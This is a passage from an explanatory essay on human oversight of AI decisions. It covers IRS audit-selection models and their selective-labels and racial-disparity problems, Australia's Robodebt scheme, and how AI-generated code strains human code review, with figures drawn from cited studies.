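If the London researchers had known only about the cancers that the original screening found, the human arm would have looked slightly better than the AI arm, with a sensitivity of 92.6% against 92.3%. With 39 months of follow-up, the AI arm looks slightly better. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but only the follow-up could show that the AI was flagging cancers years early. Without it, the 80 women with later cancers whom the AI flagged and the arbitrators dismissed would have counted as false alarms.

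Many institutions are permanently in that position. No later event proves that a post was hateful or that a job applicant deserved an interview. The institution then tends to judge everyone else against the final decision, so whoever makes that decision counts as right by definition.

This is a particular problem when the institution trains its AI on those decisions. If arbitrators wrongly reject a certain kind of flag, the AI will learn to stop raising such flags. Disagreements will become rarer and the system will look more accurate, although the AI has only learned to repeat the arbitrators' mistakes.

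An institution can partly make up for not knowing whether overruled AI flags were correct by auditing a random sample of them. New reviewers would judge each flag without knowing who raised it or how the first dispute ended. If they often agree with the AI, the arbitrators may be rejecting its opinions too readily. But agreement among reviewers isn't proof, since they may all make the same mistake. Where it would do little harm, the institution could also act on a few randomly chosen overruled flags and observe the results.

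The workload findings are easier to apply to other fields, because counting disagreements doesn't require knowing who was right. An institution can run AI in the background for a few weeks, count how many cases would go to arbitration and time how long people take to settle them. The London finding that arbitration is worthwhile is harder to apply elsewhere, because it depends on cancer being rare, on arbitrators having useful information that the AI lacked and on the relative harm of a missed cancer and a needless recall. An institution whose AI is more accurate, or whose arbitrators know less, could find that the same veto does more harm than good.

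## What happens when AI chooses which cases people examine? Evidence from tax audits

Breast screening programmes read every mammogram, but a tax agency can examine only a small fraction of the returns it receives. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied 148 million US individual returns for tax year 2014 and found that the IRS had audited about one in 190 through its ordinary programmes. Most of the others stood as filed, apart from automatic corrections such as those for arithmetic errors. The person or system that selects returns for audit therefore decides most cases by not selecting them.

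### From a score to a tax bill

The IRS has scored returns by computer since 1969. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, describes both the original method, called the discriminant function, and the newer models. In its textbook form, a discriminant score is a weighted sum,

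score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *x* is a feature of the return, such as the size of a deduction relative to income. Statisticians choose the weights that best separate past returns that an audit changed from those that it didn't. The IRS keeps its own features and weights secret so that people can't adjust their returns to avoid an audit.

The highest-scoring returns go on to classification, which determines what, if anything, an audit should examine and what kind of employee should conduct it. Employees used to classify returns by reading them, but different employees reached different conclusions about the same returns. A machine-learning model now classifies the individual returns selected by the discriminant score. It learns how the lines of a tax return usually relate to one another, calculates an expected amount for each line, and gives higher risk scores to lines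 that differ more from that amount. If people with similar returns typically give $2,000 to charity and one taxpayer claims $25,000, that line will get a high score.

The model sends its top three issues to an examiner, who can ignore them or add others. The audit then goes ahead as before, and the taxpayer can still appeal the resulting bill. According to IRS managers, automating classification freed 14 employees to do audits, which could add about $26 million a year in tax assessments.

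The IRS uses a similar model to find unusual returns from companies with assets of $10 million to $250 million. Human classifiers review the returns it flags without seeing its scores, so the scores can't anchor their judgment. Individual examiners are less protected from anchoring because they receive the three issues the model identified along with the file.

These newer models flag unusual returns, which are not always wrong. The taxpayer who claimed $25,000 may really have donated that much. If most people in some trade leave out their cash income, a return that leaves it out will look normal.

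### What the taxpayer can contest

This arrangement differs from both human-on-appeal and AI checking because AI goes first but decides only whom the IRS examines. A false alarm therefore takes up the taxpayer's time and causes worry, but it needn't lead to a wrong bill.

Taxpayers can appeal the bill that results from an audit. Someone who thinks the IRS had no good reason to select them can't easily argue this without knowing the selection criteria, and if the audit clears them, they have no bill to appeal. TIGTA cites an earlier finding that nearly half of the company audits selected with an older scoring model in fiscal years 2015 to 2018 ended with no change to the return. The IRS calls this share the no-change rate and uses it as a main measure of how well it selects returns to audit.

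When the IRS instead passes over a return that hides income, the error goes uncontested, and other taxpayers pay for it without knowing.

### More models and fewer people

The IRS listed 126 AI projects in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to GAO's March 2026 report. Seventy-seven of the 126 were still in development. The rise overstates how fast the agency adopted AI, because 43 projects had begun before August 2022 but the IRS added them to its internal list only in 2023 or later. The list also left out several AI tools for building criminal cases that the IRS had hired contractors to provide.

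Even this list doesn't cover everything that affects selection. The Star-Telegram reports that the IRS has about 700 case-selection methods spread over more than 100 systems, according to a document obtained by the publication Tax Notes.

The IRS was losing the people who could do this work. Its research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI between January and May 2025, and the team that oversees AI projects lost more than three-quarters of its staff. A separate technology team paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects. GAO found that the IRS had not identified which AI skills it lacked and had no plan for replacing them. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to produce such a plan.

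Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the IRS had hired more than 4,000 people in 2026 by October, but its headcount had barely changed since it cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. In *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, Cohn (2026) describes a report that found the IRS now has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

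Losing auditors limits what a selection model can do. One official told GAO that the IRS might never deploy a model for ranking returns because the programme might no longer have staff to audit them. Fewer audits also produce fewer results for training the next model.

### Returns that nobody checks

When an audit ends, the IRS learns whether the model was right about that return, but TIGTA found that the IRS often didn't use this information. The newer models were trained mainly on current returns, and the IRS had no adequate process to tell whether they worked better than the methods they replaced. It had no specific data on the results of audits picked by the company model. The first 82 large partnerships chosen with another model had average assets of more than $10 billion, and their audits had not yet finished.

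TIGTA recommended that the IRS feed audit results back into its models, so that they stop flagging issues that rarely lead to a change and start flagging problems that they missed but examiners keep finding. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing, but a federal listing of TIGTA's recommendations still shows this one as open.

The advice is sound, but on its own it could leave the models permanently missing the same kinds of cases. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. An agency learns the truth (the "label") only about the cases it selects, so it discovers the model's false alarms but not the cases the model missed.

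Suppose a model gives high scores to 10,000 tax returns and low scores to 90,000. Of the high-scoring returns, 60% are wrong, compared with 10% of the low-scoring ones. These figures are invented. The agency doesn't know the error rates, and it has enough staff for 1,000 audits.

| | 1,000 high-scoring returns | 1,000 returns drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring returns audited | 1,000 | about 100 |
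| Low-scoring returns audited | 0 | about 900 |
| Wrong returns found | 600 | about 150 |
| What the agency learns about the other 90,000 | Nothing | About 10% are wrong |

The agency that follows the model finds four times as many wrong returns and can report a no-change rate of only 40%. But 9,000 of the 15,000 wrong returns are in the group it never audits. If it retrains the model on its own audit results, the new data will improve the model's ranking only for the kinds of return it already picks.

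Examiners can partly correct this by finding issues the model didn't suggest, but only on returns that reach them. The IRS has also begun reviewing a sample of the large partnerships its model rated as having no risk, which is a direct way to look for problems the model missed.

### Random audits and their cost

The IRS's main defence against selective labels is its National Research Program, which draws returns at random within groups defined by features such as income and self-employment. Examiners check each return almost line by line. Even a return with a very low score can be selected, so the results show what ordinary audits miss. The IRS relies on these audits to train the discriminant score.

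In the example above, random selection makes the agency miss 450 wrong returns that it would otherwise have found. It also puts people through an intensive audit when nothing about their returns looks suspicious. An agency under pressure to raise revenue will find both effects hard to defend, because the benefit, better selection, comes later.

The IRS has cut the programme heavily, which it attributes to declining resources. GAO's *Tax Gap* gives the sample as about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001, 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. The IRS now also uses AI to help choose the sample. For 2021, it drew 1,500 returns at random from subgroups based partly on how useful they might be for training the model on new kinds of error. It chose the other 2,500 because the model predicted that an audit would greatly change the tax bill.

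The 1,500 still give every return a chance of selection. The model picked the 2,500 because they looked bad, so those audits may be productive but can't reveal the model's misses in the same way. The programme used to include more than 2,500 returns a year claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to people with low or moderate earnings. It now includes fewer than 500, which more than doubles the margin of error for that group, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

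Even random audits miss some unpaid tax. The IRS estimates how much by comparing its examiners with a hypothetical best examiner. For tax years 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised the estimate of tax unpaid because of individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. GAO noted that nobody knows whether the adjustment is too large or too small. Officials said they couldn't test it by auditing the same taxpayer twice, so they can't use the equivalent of a second reading in breast screening. In one pilot, two groups of examiners independently looked for problems in the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million, and generally picked out different issues.

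### How the choice of target changed who was audited

Random audits also let researchers test selection rules that the IRS has never used. Elzayn and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS or the Treasury, analyzed nearly 72,000 random audits to investigate why the agency audits Black taxpayers more often than others.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers first estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They used Bayes' rule, which starts from the share of the population that is Black and adjusts it for each clue. If 12% of people are Black, the starting odds are about 0.14 to 1. Suppose, using invented factors, that a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, their surname three times as common and their neighbourhood four times as common. Together these multiply the odds by 24,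 to about 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 77%. This calculation assumes the clues are independent once race is known, which is not quite true.

They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One counted each taxpayer partly in each group, according to the probability that the taxpayer belonged to it. This tends to understate the gap because it blurs the groups. The other fitted a straight line relating the probability of being Black to the chance of an audit. This tends to overstate the gap because names and neighbourhoods also reflect things like income. The researchers checked both tendencies against about 2.5 million tax records they had matched to North Carolina voters who had stated their race.

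The true gap therefore probably lies between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap came from audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim it, but the larger factor was that the IRS audited Black claimants far more often than other claimants.

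Officials weren't choosing these people by race. An automated system called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited claimants without human review. It compares returns with records such as child custody orders to look for people who have claimed too much in credits. The researchers simulated other targets while keeping the number of claimant audits the same.

| How the system picks claimants to audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
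|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment from any cause | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment from any cause | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the system looks for the most unpaid tax from any cause. The claimants who owed the most had usually hidden business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants were more likely to have claimed a child who didn't meet the rules, a mistake that a search for overclaimed credits finds. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates may contribute, since people generally can't claim an unmarried partner's child, even one they help support.

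The target doesn't explain the whole gap. Selecting on predicted overclaims produces a larger gap than selecting on actual ones, so prediction errors probably add to it. For example, birth records more often lacked the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers, which may make it harder for the system to confirm that their claims are valid.

Changing the target would be expensive. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, and such returns would rise from 3% of these audits to 93%. In the simulations, the average underpayment per audited return rose from $5,952 to $10,164, more than enough to cover the extra cost. But without more money, the IRS would have to audit far fewer claimants and might find less unpaid tax in total.

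Lowering the no-change rate can also be the wrong goal. TIGTA reports that when the IRS piloted a new model for choosing individual returns, audits produced more tax per hour of work but also cleared more people. An agency that cares mainly about revenue would adopt that model, while one that wants to avoid bothering honest taxpayers might not. The IRS had not decided whether to adopt it.

No single appeal could have revealed the racial gap. It took data on everyone, plus a random sample, to show that the system was passing over people who owed more.

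In a letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) said its own work had confirmed the general findings. It promised to substantially reduce audits by letter that focused on certain credits, and had already changed how its risk score used information about where children live. It was also piloting two alternative ways to select claimants. These steps put more weight on the overall distribution of audits, but they don't give individuals a new way to contest being selected.

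### When nobody answers the letter

Choosing a case is separate from deciding it only if someone examines the case in between. Most audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit consist of a letter asking for proof. About two-thirds of these audits take place before the IRS pays the refund, and it withholds the disputed money until the audit ends. If the taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS normally refuses the credit, so the computer's selection in effect decides the case even though no examiner has found a mistake.

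GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) reports that 25% to 36% of audits from the Dependent Database closed because the taxpayer didn't respond, depending on the year. Some of these people presumably knew they weren't entitled to the money. Others may have moved house, struggled with English or had no bank records to send. IRS officials said past research didn't suggest that many of these taxpayers were eligible, but accepted that some probably were.

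The IRS also counted these unanswered audits as successes. Because the refund changed, they went into the statistics as a "change", which lowered the no-change rate. The agency then used past results to plan future audits. Suppose that for two types of return, audits clear 20% of the people who reply. If 10% of people don't reply for the first type and 40% don't for the second, the no-change rates are

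0.9 × 20% = 18% and 0.6 × 20% = 12%

The second type looks like the better target only because more people didn't reply. A system that learns from these figures may select people who are unlikely to answer letters. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply, so this could also widen the racial gap. However, officials estimated that unanswered letters overstated mistakes to a similar degree for Black and other taxpayers.

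GAO recommended calculating the no-change rate without these cases, and the IRS agreed. Similarly, if the IRS follows TIGTA's advice about feeding results back into the models, it should not treat an audit in which the taxpayer never responded as one in which an examiner confirmed a mistake.

Inside the agency, AI may also move from selecting cases towards influencing how they are decided. Bracken (2026) reports in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* that the IRS is piloting an AI agent to help staff with "rote" tasks after its systems flag possible fraud. An agent that gathers documents would leave the examiner's job intact, but one that summarises the evidence might not, if a busy examiner reads only the summary.

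### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency went much further with a scheme known as Robodebt, which it ran between 2015 and 2019 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. When those figures seemed to disagree with the agency's records, the agency asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't produce old payslips, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

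Suppose someone was out of work and on benefits for half the year, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. They correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging their A$26,000 over 26 fortnights makes it look as though they earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid A$13,000 while claiming benefits.

A mismatch like this is a reasonable ground for looking at someone's file. Before the scheme, staff used mismatches in roughly that way and could ask employers for the missing details. Under Robodebt, the agency treated a mismatch as proof unless the recipient disproved it. The software could do harm without machine learning because the main fault was in what the agency let its output decide.

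Some people appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The rulings were unpublished and weren't binding in other cases, and the agency kept using the method without challenging them. The government conceded that averaging alone was not enough only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

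Putting the burden of proof on the recipient affected who paid. Someone who owes nothing will still contest a debt only if

*q* × *D* > *c*

where *D* is the debt, *q* is the chance they think they have of winning and *c* is what contesting it costs them in money, time and stress. Take a wrongful debt of A$2,000. A person with all their payslips might put their chance at 90% and the cost at A$200, so they contest it. Another person, whose employer closed years ago, might put their chance at 30% and the cost at A$1,500, so they pay. The agency sees one debt disputed and another settled, and may conclude that the second was right.

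The burden of proof also affects how carefully an agency selects cases. An automated letter costs almost nothing to send, so if silence counts as an admission, even a weak suspicion is worth a letter. If an official must establish the mistake first, each weak case uses up staff time, and the agency has a reason to improve its model. Requiring officials to do this slows the process and lets some people keep money they shouldn't have, but it avoids charging others for mistakes they didn't make.

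An agency that can't afford to investigate every unanswered letter could investigate a random sample, using employers' records, phone calls or visits. If many of the people who didn't answer turn out to owe nothing, the agency should stop treating silence as proof that someone owes tax. It should also reopen the other cases itself, because people who didn't answer the first letter are unlikely to file an appeal.

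## How much can human reviewers check? Evidence from code review

Many software teams expect someone to review every change before it joins the shared code, whereas a tax agency can leave most returns unexamined. AI now writes changes faster than people can read them, so code review shows what happens when the first pass produces more cases than human reviewers can handle.

### AI in both tiers

A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which asks the team to merge it into the shared code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) point out that review catches mistakes and also spreads knowledge. Reviewers teach less experienced colleagues and learn how the program is changing.

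AI now writes much of the code. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that AI generates 75% of new code at Google. AI also reviews code, and some firms want it to do both jobs without people. Newman and colleagues quote one, StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. But guidelines from Debian, an open-source project, and OWASP, a software security group, require a person to review every pull request.

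### A company that tripled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave developers AI coding tools without usage limits. The data cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of new ones as AI-written.

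After ten months, the company had nearly doubled its output per developer. It also had more active developers, so total pull requests reached 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of all pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
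| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| AI reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 1,000 pull requests the company once had, it now had 3,100. These percentages imply that the number that got a written comment from a person rose from about 390 to 650, so reviewers didn't do less work. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 110 to 990.

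He and colleagues call an approval without a comment a silent approval. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled during the study, while the number of pull requests they commented on stayed at about three a month. Some silent approvals probably followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, and AI reviewers may already have pointed out the obvious problems. Still, if reviewers had read the extra changes as closely as before, they would probably have commented on more pull requests.

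The changes that did get a full review took longer. Before the surge, 90% of pull requests with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first work on them. At the peak, it took 114 hours for 90% to be finished, and in 2026 it still took about 73. The company's overall times recovered mainly because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

### Why steady revert rates are only partly reassuring

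A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused a problem. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the study. Developers who submitted an AI-labelled change were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that slower damage is possible.

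The number of bad changes can grow even when their share stays stable, which is one reason for caution. After developers adopted AI, their reverts grew about 1.4 times while their pull requests grew 1.8 times. Users therefore met more bad changes, even though these were a smaller share of the total. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than either, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these repaired old defects or new ones.

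A revert also requires someone to notice the problem and trace it to a particular change. The revert rate therefore does not count uncontested errors such as security holes that nobody has found, or code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. The AI label was also not assigned at random, so the labelled changes may have been safer to begin with.

### The capacity calculation

Whether reviewers can keep up depends on their load:

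load = (number of cases × minutes per case) / minutes of reviewer time

Suppose a team gets 1,000 changes a week and each needs a 20-minute review, for a total of about 333 hours. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. At eight hours each, the team would need about 42 reviewers.

With the growth that He and colleagues found, the team would have 3,100 changes to review in 30,000 minutes of reviewer time, or 9.7 minutes per change. If reviewers still spent 20 minutes on each, the load would be 207% of the time available, and more than half the changes would never get a review.

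The time available per line probably fell even more, because the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on 35 lines reads fewer than two lines a minute, but would have to read more than six a minute to finish 61 lines in 9.7 minutes.

Reviewers also have less information for deciding which changes they can read quickly. Developers told Newman and colleagues that they used to read a trusted coworker's code less closely, but can't rely on that coworker's reputation if they don't know how much of the code AI wrote. In the survey, 49% said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said it had become less common.

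### Why queues grow and reviewers stop reading

Problems start well before the load reaches 100%, because changes don't arrive evenly. In a standard model with one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary widely, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = minutes per case × load / (1 − load)

For 20-minute reviews, this gives the following waits.

| Load | Average wait |
|---|---|
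| 50% | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 95% | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| 99% | 33 hours |

These are hours of reviewing time, so a person who reviews for eight hours a week would need about four weeks to get through 33 hours. Sharing the queue among several reviewers shortens the wait, but the wait still rises steeply as the load approaches 100%.

The rise is steep because reviewers can't save unused time from quiet days and can clear a backlog only in the time new cases leave free. At 80% load, a reviewer who falls ten hours behind needs about 50 hours of reviewing time to catch up. At 95% load, catching up takes 200 hours, and another busy spell will probably start before then.

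Skimming shortens the wait almost immediately. If the reviewer at 95% load spends ten minutes on each change instead of 20, the load falls to 47.5% and the average wait drops from over six hours to nine minutes. Authors will notice the improvement the same week. The defects the reviewer misses will surface later, if at all, and by then nobody may connect them with a hurried approval.

Developers report feeling this pressure. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 of them at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more, about 9% of those they invited. Of those surveyed, 42% said they had felt pressure to review faster more often since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 13% said they had felt it less often. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%. One interviewee said code authors "want an approval, they don't want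 a review".

A team that doesn't have time to review every change properly could do so for only some of them. Suppose 310 of the 3,100 changes contain a serious defect, and, to use invented rates, a reviewer finds it 60% of the time in 20 minutes but only 35% of the time in 9.7. Skimming every change would find about 109 defects. In about the same time, the team could give 1,500 changes a full review, and if its triage placed 80% of the defects in that group, reviewers would find about 149. Triage finds more defects than skimming as long as the group contains more than 58% of them, and choosing changes at random would put about 48% there. A fairly crude risk score might therefore be good enough, though the other 1,600 changes would depend entirely on AI.

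### How much AI reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 open-source pull requests, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The AI wasn't told there was a bug. The best system, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, mentioned the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. An Anthropic model released five months earlier reached 47.7%.

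People noticed some of these bugs only after merging the change. The best AI reviewer found 64.2% of those, so it could have caught many mistakes the original reviewers missed. This strongly supports having AI check every change, including those a person has already approved.

The same test suggests that human time is most useful on large, mixed changes and on bugs that depend on code elsewhere in the program, because AI reviewers did worse on both. They also did much worse on 800 pull requests from a large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project.

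Reviewers also have to recognize sound code, but every change in this test contained a known bug. The test therefore doesn't show how often AI raises false alarms, which someone has to deal with.

### How often developers take AI's advice

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Many comments suggested replacement code. Developers adopted 56.5% of these suggestions when they came from people and 16.6% when they came from AI.

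However, AI made far more suggestions than people did (88,011 against 25,673). Given the adoption rates, developers used about as many suggestions from AI as from people (roughly 14,600 and 14,500), but they had to consider about six AI suggestions for each one they used, compared with fewer than two from people. If assessing a suggestion takes two minutes, developers spend about 12 minutes for each AI suggestion they use and about three and a half for each human one.

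A low adoption rate can also understate how many suggestions were useful. The researchers looked at 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply. The AI was wrong in 28.7% of cases. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the code in a different way, so the AI had probably spotted a real problem. In 16.4%, the suggestion was unnecessary or the code already dealt with the problem.

People also use reviews to understand a change, which AI rarely attempts. More than 95% of the AI comments either proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. When people reviewed code written by other people, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand the change, such as asking why the author had removed something. Such questions can reveal that a change runs without errors but does the wrong thing, which a search for bugs may miss.

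### Whether AI review lightens the load

An AI reviewer can save time on each change and still leave maintainers, the people who look after a project, with more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied Copilot Reviewer, which GitHub introduced in February 2025. The study compared 689 maintainers who began using it with others who had not yet started, across 3,937 projects.

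After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from bots kept rising. Most of these bots were simple programs that follow fixed rules, for example to update a component. AI agents accounted for very few of the pull requests.

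By the capacity calculation, AI must make each review at least 9% shorter to make up for 10% more cases, a saving of nearly two minutes on a 20-minute review. Reading the extra comments uses up some of that saving, much as arbitration did in breast screening.

Copilot may have helped with human submissions. At any given moment, people's pull requests that Copilot had reviewed were about 4% more likely to merge than all the pull requests it had not reviewed, whether from people or bots. Bots' pull requests that it had reviewed were about 21% less likely to merge than that same group. Most of the unreviewed pull requests came from people, so the result for bots may mainly reflect how slowly their submissions merge anyway.

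Copilot may not have caused the increase in workload either. Maintainers chose when to adopt it, and those who expected a busy period had the most reason to. Similarly, in the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because heavy workloads had led them to try it. Yet 68% of users said it made their reviews faster and 78% said it made them better. Reviewers can work faster and still struggle to keep up if the number of changes grows faster than the time saved, but these survey results are people's impressions of their own work.

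In a controlled experiment cited by Yang and colleagues, expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The AI had drawn their attention to whatever it had commented on.

### Whether AI should comment first

Zhong and colleagues compared different orders of review in 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. They grouped the projects by how they had adopted AI. Some had adopted reviewers based on large language models early and used them for almost everything. These older tools comment on the text of a change, while later AI agents can also search the project and run tests. The table compares reviews involving agents with reviews by people alone.

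| How the project adopted AI | Share of projects | AI agent commented first | AI agent apparently joined after people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | Faster | No clear difference |
| Early and heavily, with language-model reviewers | 22% | No clear difference | Slower |
| Rapidly, once agents arrived | 32% | Faster | No clear difference |

This correlation seems to favour letting AI go first, but projects didn't choose the order at random. For example, agent-first reviews included more routine maintenance, which may be easier to approve.

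The measure of speed is also awkward because it divides the number of days a review took by the size of the change. A 100-line change approved in one day counts as ten days per 1,000 lines, while a 1,000-line change approved in two days counts as two. In the two groups where agent-first reviews looked faster, they also tended to involve larger changes. Size can't fully explain the difference, though, because agent-first reviews in those groups were also less likely to take more than two days, whatever the size of the change.

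The reviews may have been faster partly because people read less. In most of the faster reviews, the agent inspected the change and posted a summary, then a person replied with one short comment. One reviewer couldn't reproduce the bug a change was meant to fix but thought the change looked reasonable, and the project merged it. Such a short reply could be a sensible use of the agent's work or a case of automation bias, and the timing data look the same either way.

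Neither order improved the researchers' measures of quality, which were warning signs about the review process, such as a very large change or a missing description, and didn't include the number of bugs. At least one sign appeared in 78% to 84% of agent-first reviews, compared with 71% to 75% of human-only ones. The main difference was in how often one reviewer handled at least half of an author's pull requests. That is almost bound to happen when a project sends everything to the same AI, so it is weak evidence that the reviews were worse. It does leave the project heavily exposed to whatever that reviewer tends to miss.

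### When AI reviews AI

Shared blind spots matter most if AI also wrote the code. Suppose an AI author introduces 100 bugs and an AI reviewer normally catches 72% of bugs, so it would miss 28. If 40 of the bugs come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, and it catches only 20% of those, it would miss about 49 in total. Running the same reviewer again might catch most of the 17 ordinary bugs it missed, but few of the 32 shared ones. The 72% is close to the best score in the test by Yang and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

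An author and a reviewer might share a misunderstanding because they use the same model, or because the reviewer believes what the author tells it. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers trusted misleading change descriptions or code comments, both of which AI often writes too. In the doctors' trial described earlier, the doctor's answer similarly influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis. A team could reduce this risk by having the reviewer examine the original request and the code before it sees the author's explanation.

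Of the conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, 928 began with an AI agent commenting on an AI agent's code, and in 94% of these the agent was reviewing its own work. About 31% of the 928 led to a related change in the code after the agent's opening comments, compared with about 25% when AI reviewed code from human accounts. So AI can find things worth changing in its own code. But these figures cover only the problems the AI mentioned, and leave out any that it missed both when writing the code and when reviewing it.

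The test by Yang and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either. Its pull requests date from 2015 to 2026, so people wrote many of them before AI agents existed. An AI reviewer that finds 72% of the bugs in this collection might find a smaller share in code written by the same model. A model may also favour the output of related models, so Yang and colleagues scored the reviews by the majority verdict of AI judges from three companies.

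People often don't review AI-written code on GitHub. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found that 61% had no review. AI alone reviewed most of the rest, and a person helped review only about 16% of the total.

This isn't necessarily because people neglect AI's work in particular. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of those written by AI and 31% of those written by humans. But about 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written changes. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much people are checking.

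A team that lets AI both write and approve code can test for shared blind spots by planting known bugs in AI-written changes and comparing reviewers built on different models. It also needs a random audit, because planted bugs may not resemble real ones. In the earlier example, giving 100 randomly chosen changes a full 20-minute review each week would use about 7% of the reviewers' time. After three months, the team would have audited 1,300 changes, enough to estimate a defect rate of about 2% to within 0.8 percentage points, provided the auditors recognise the defects.
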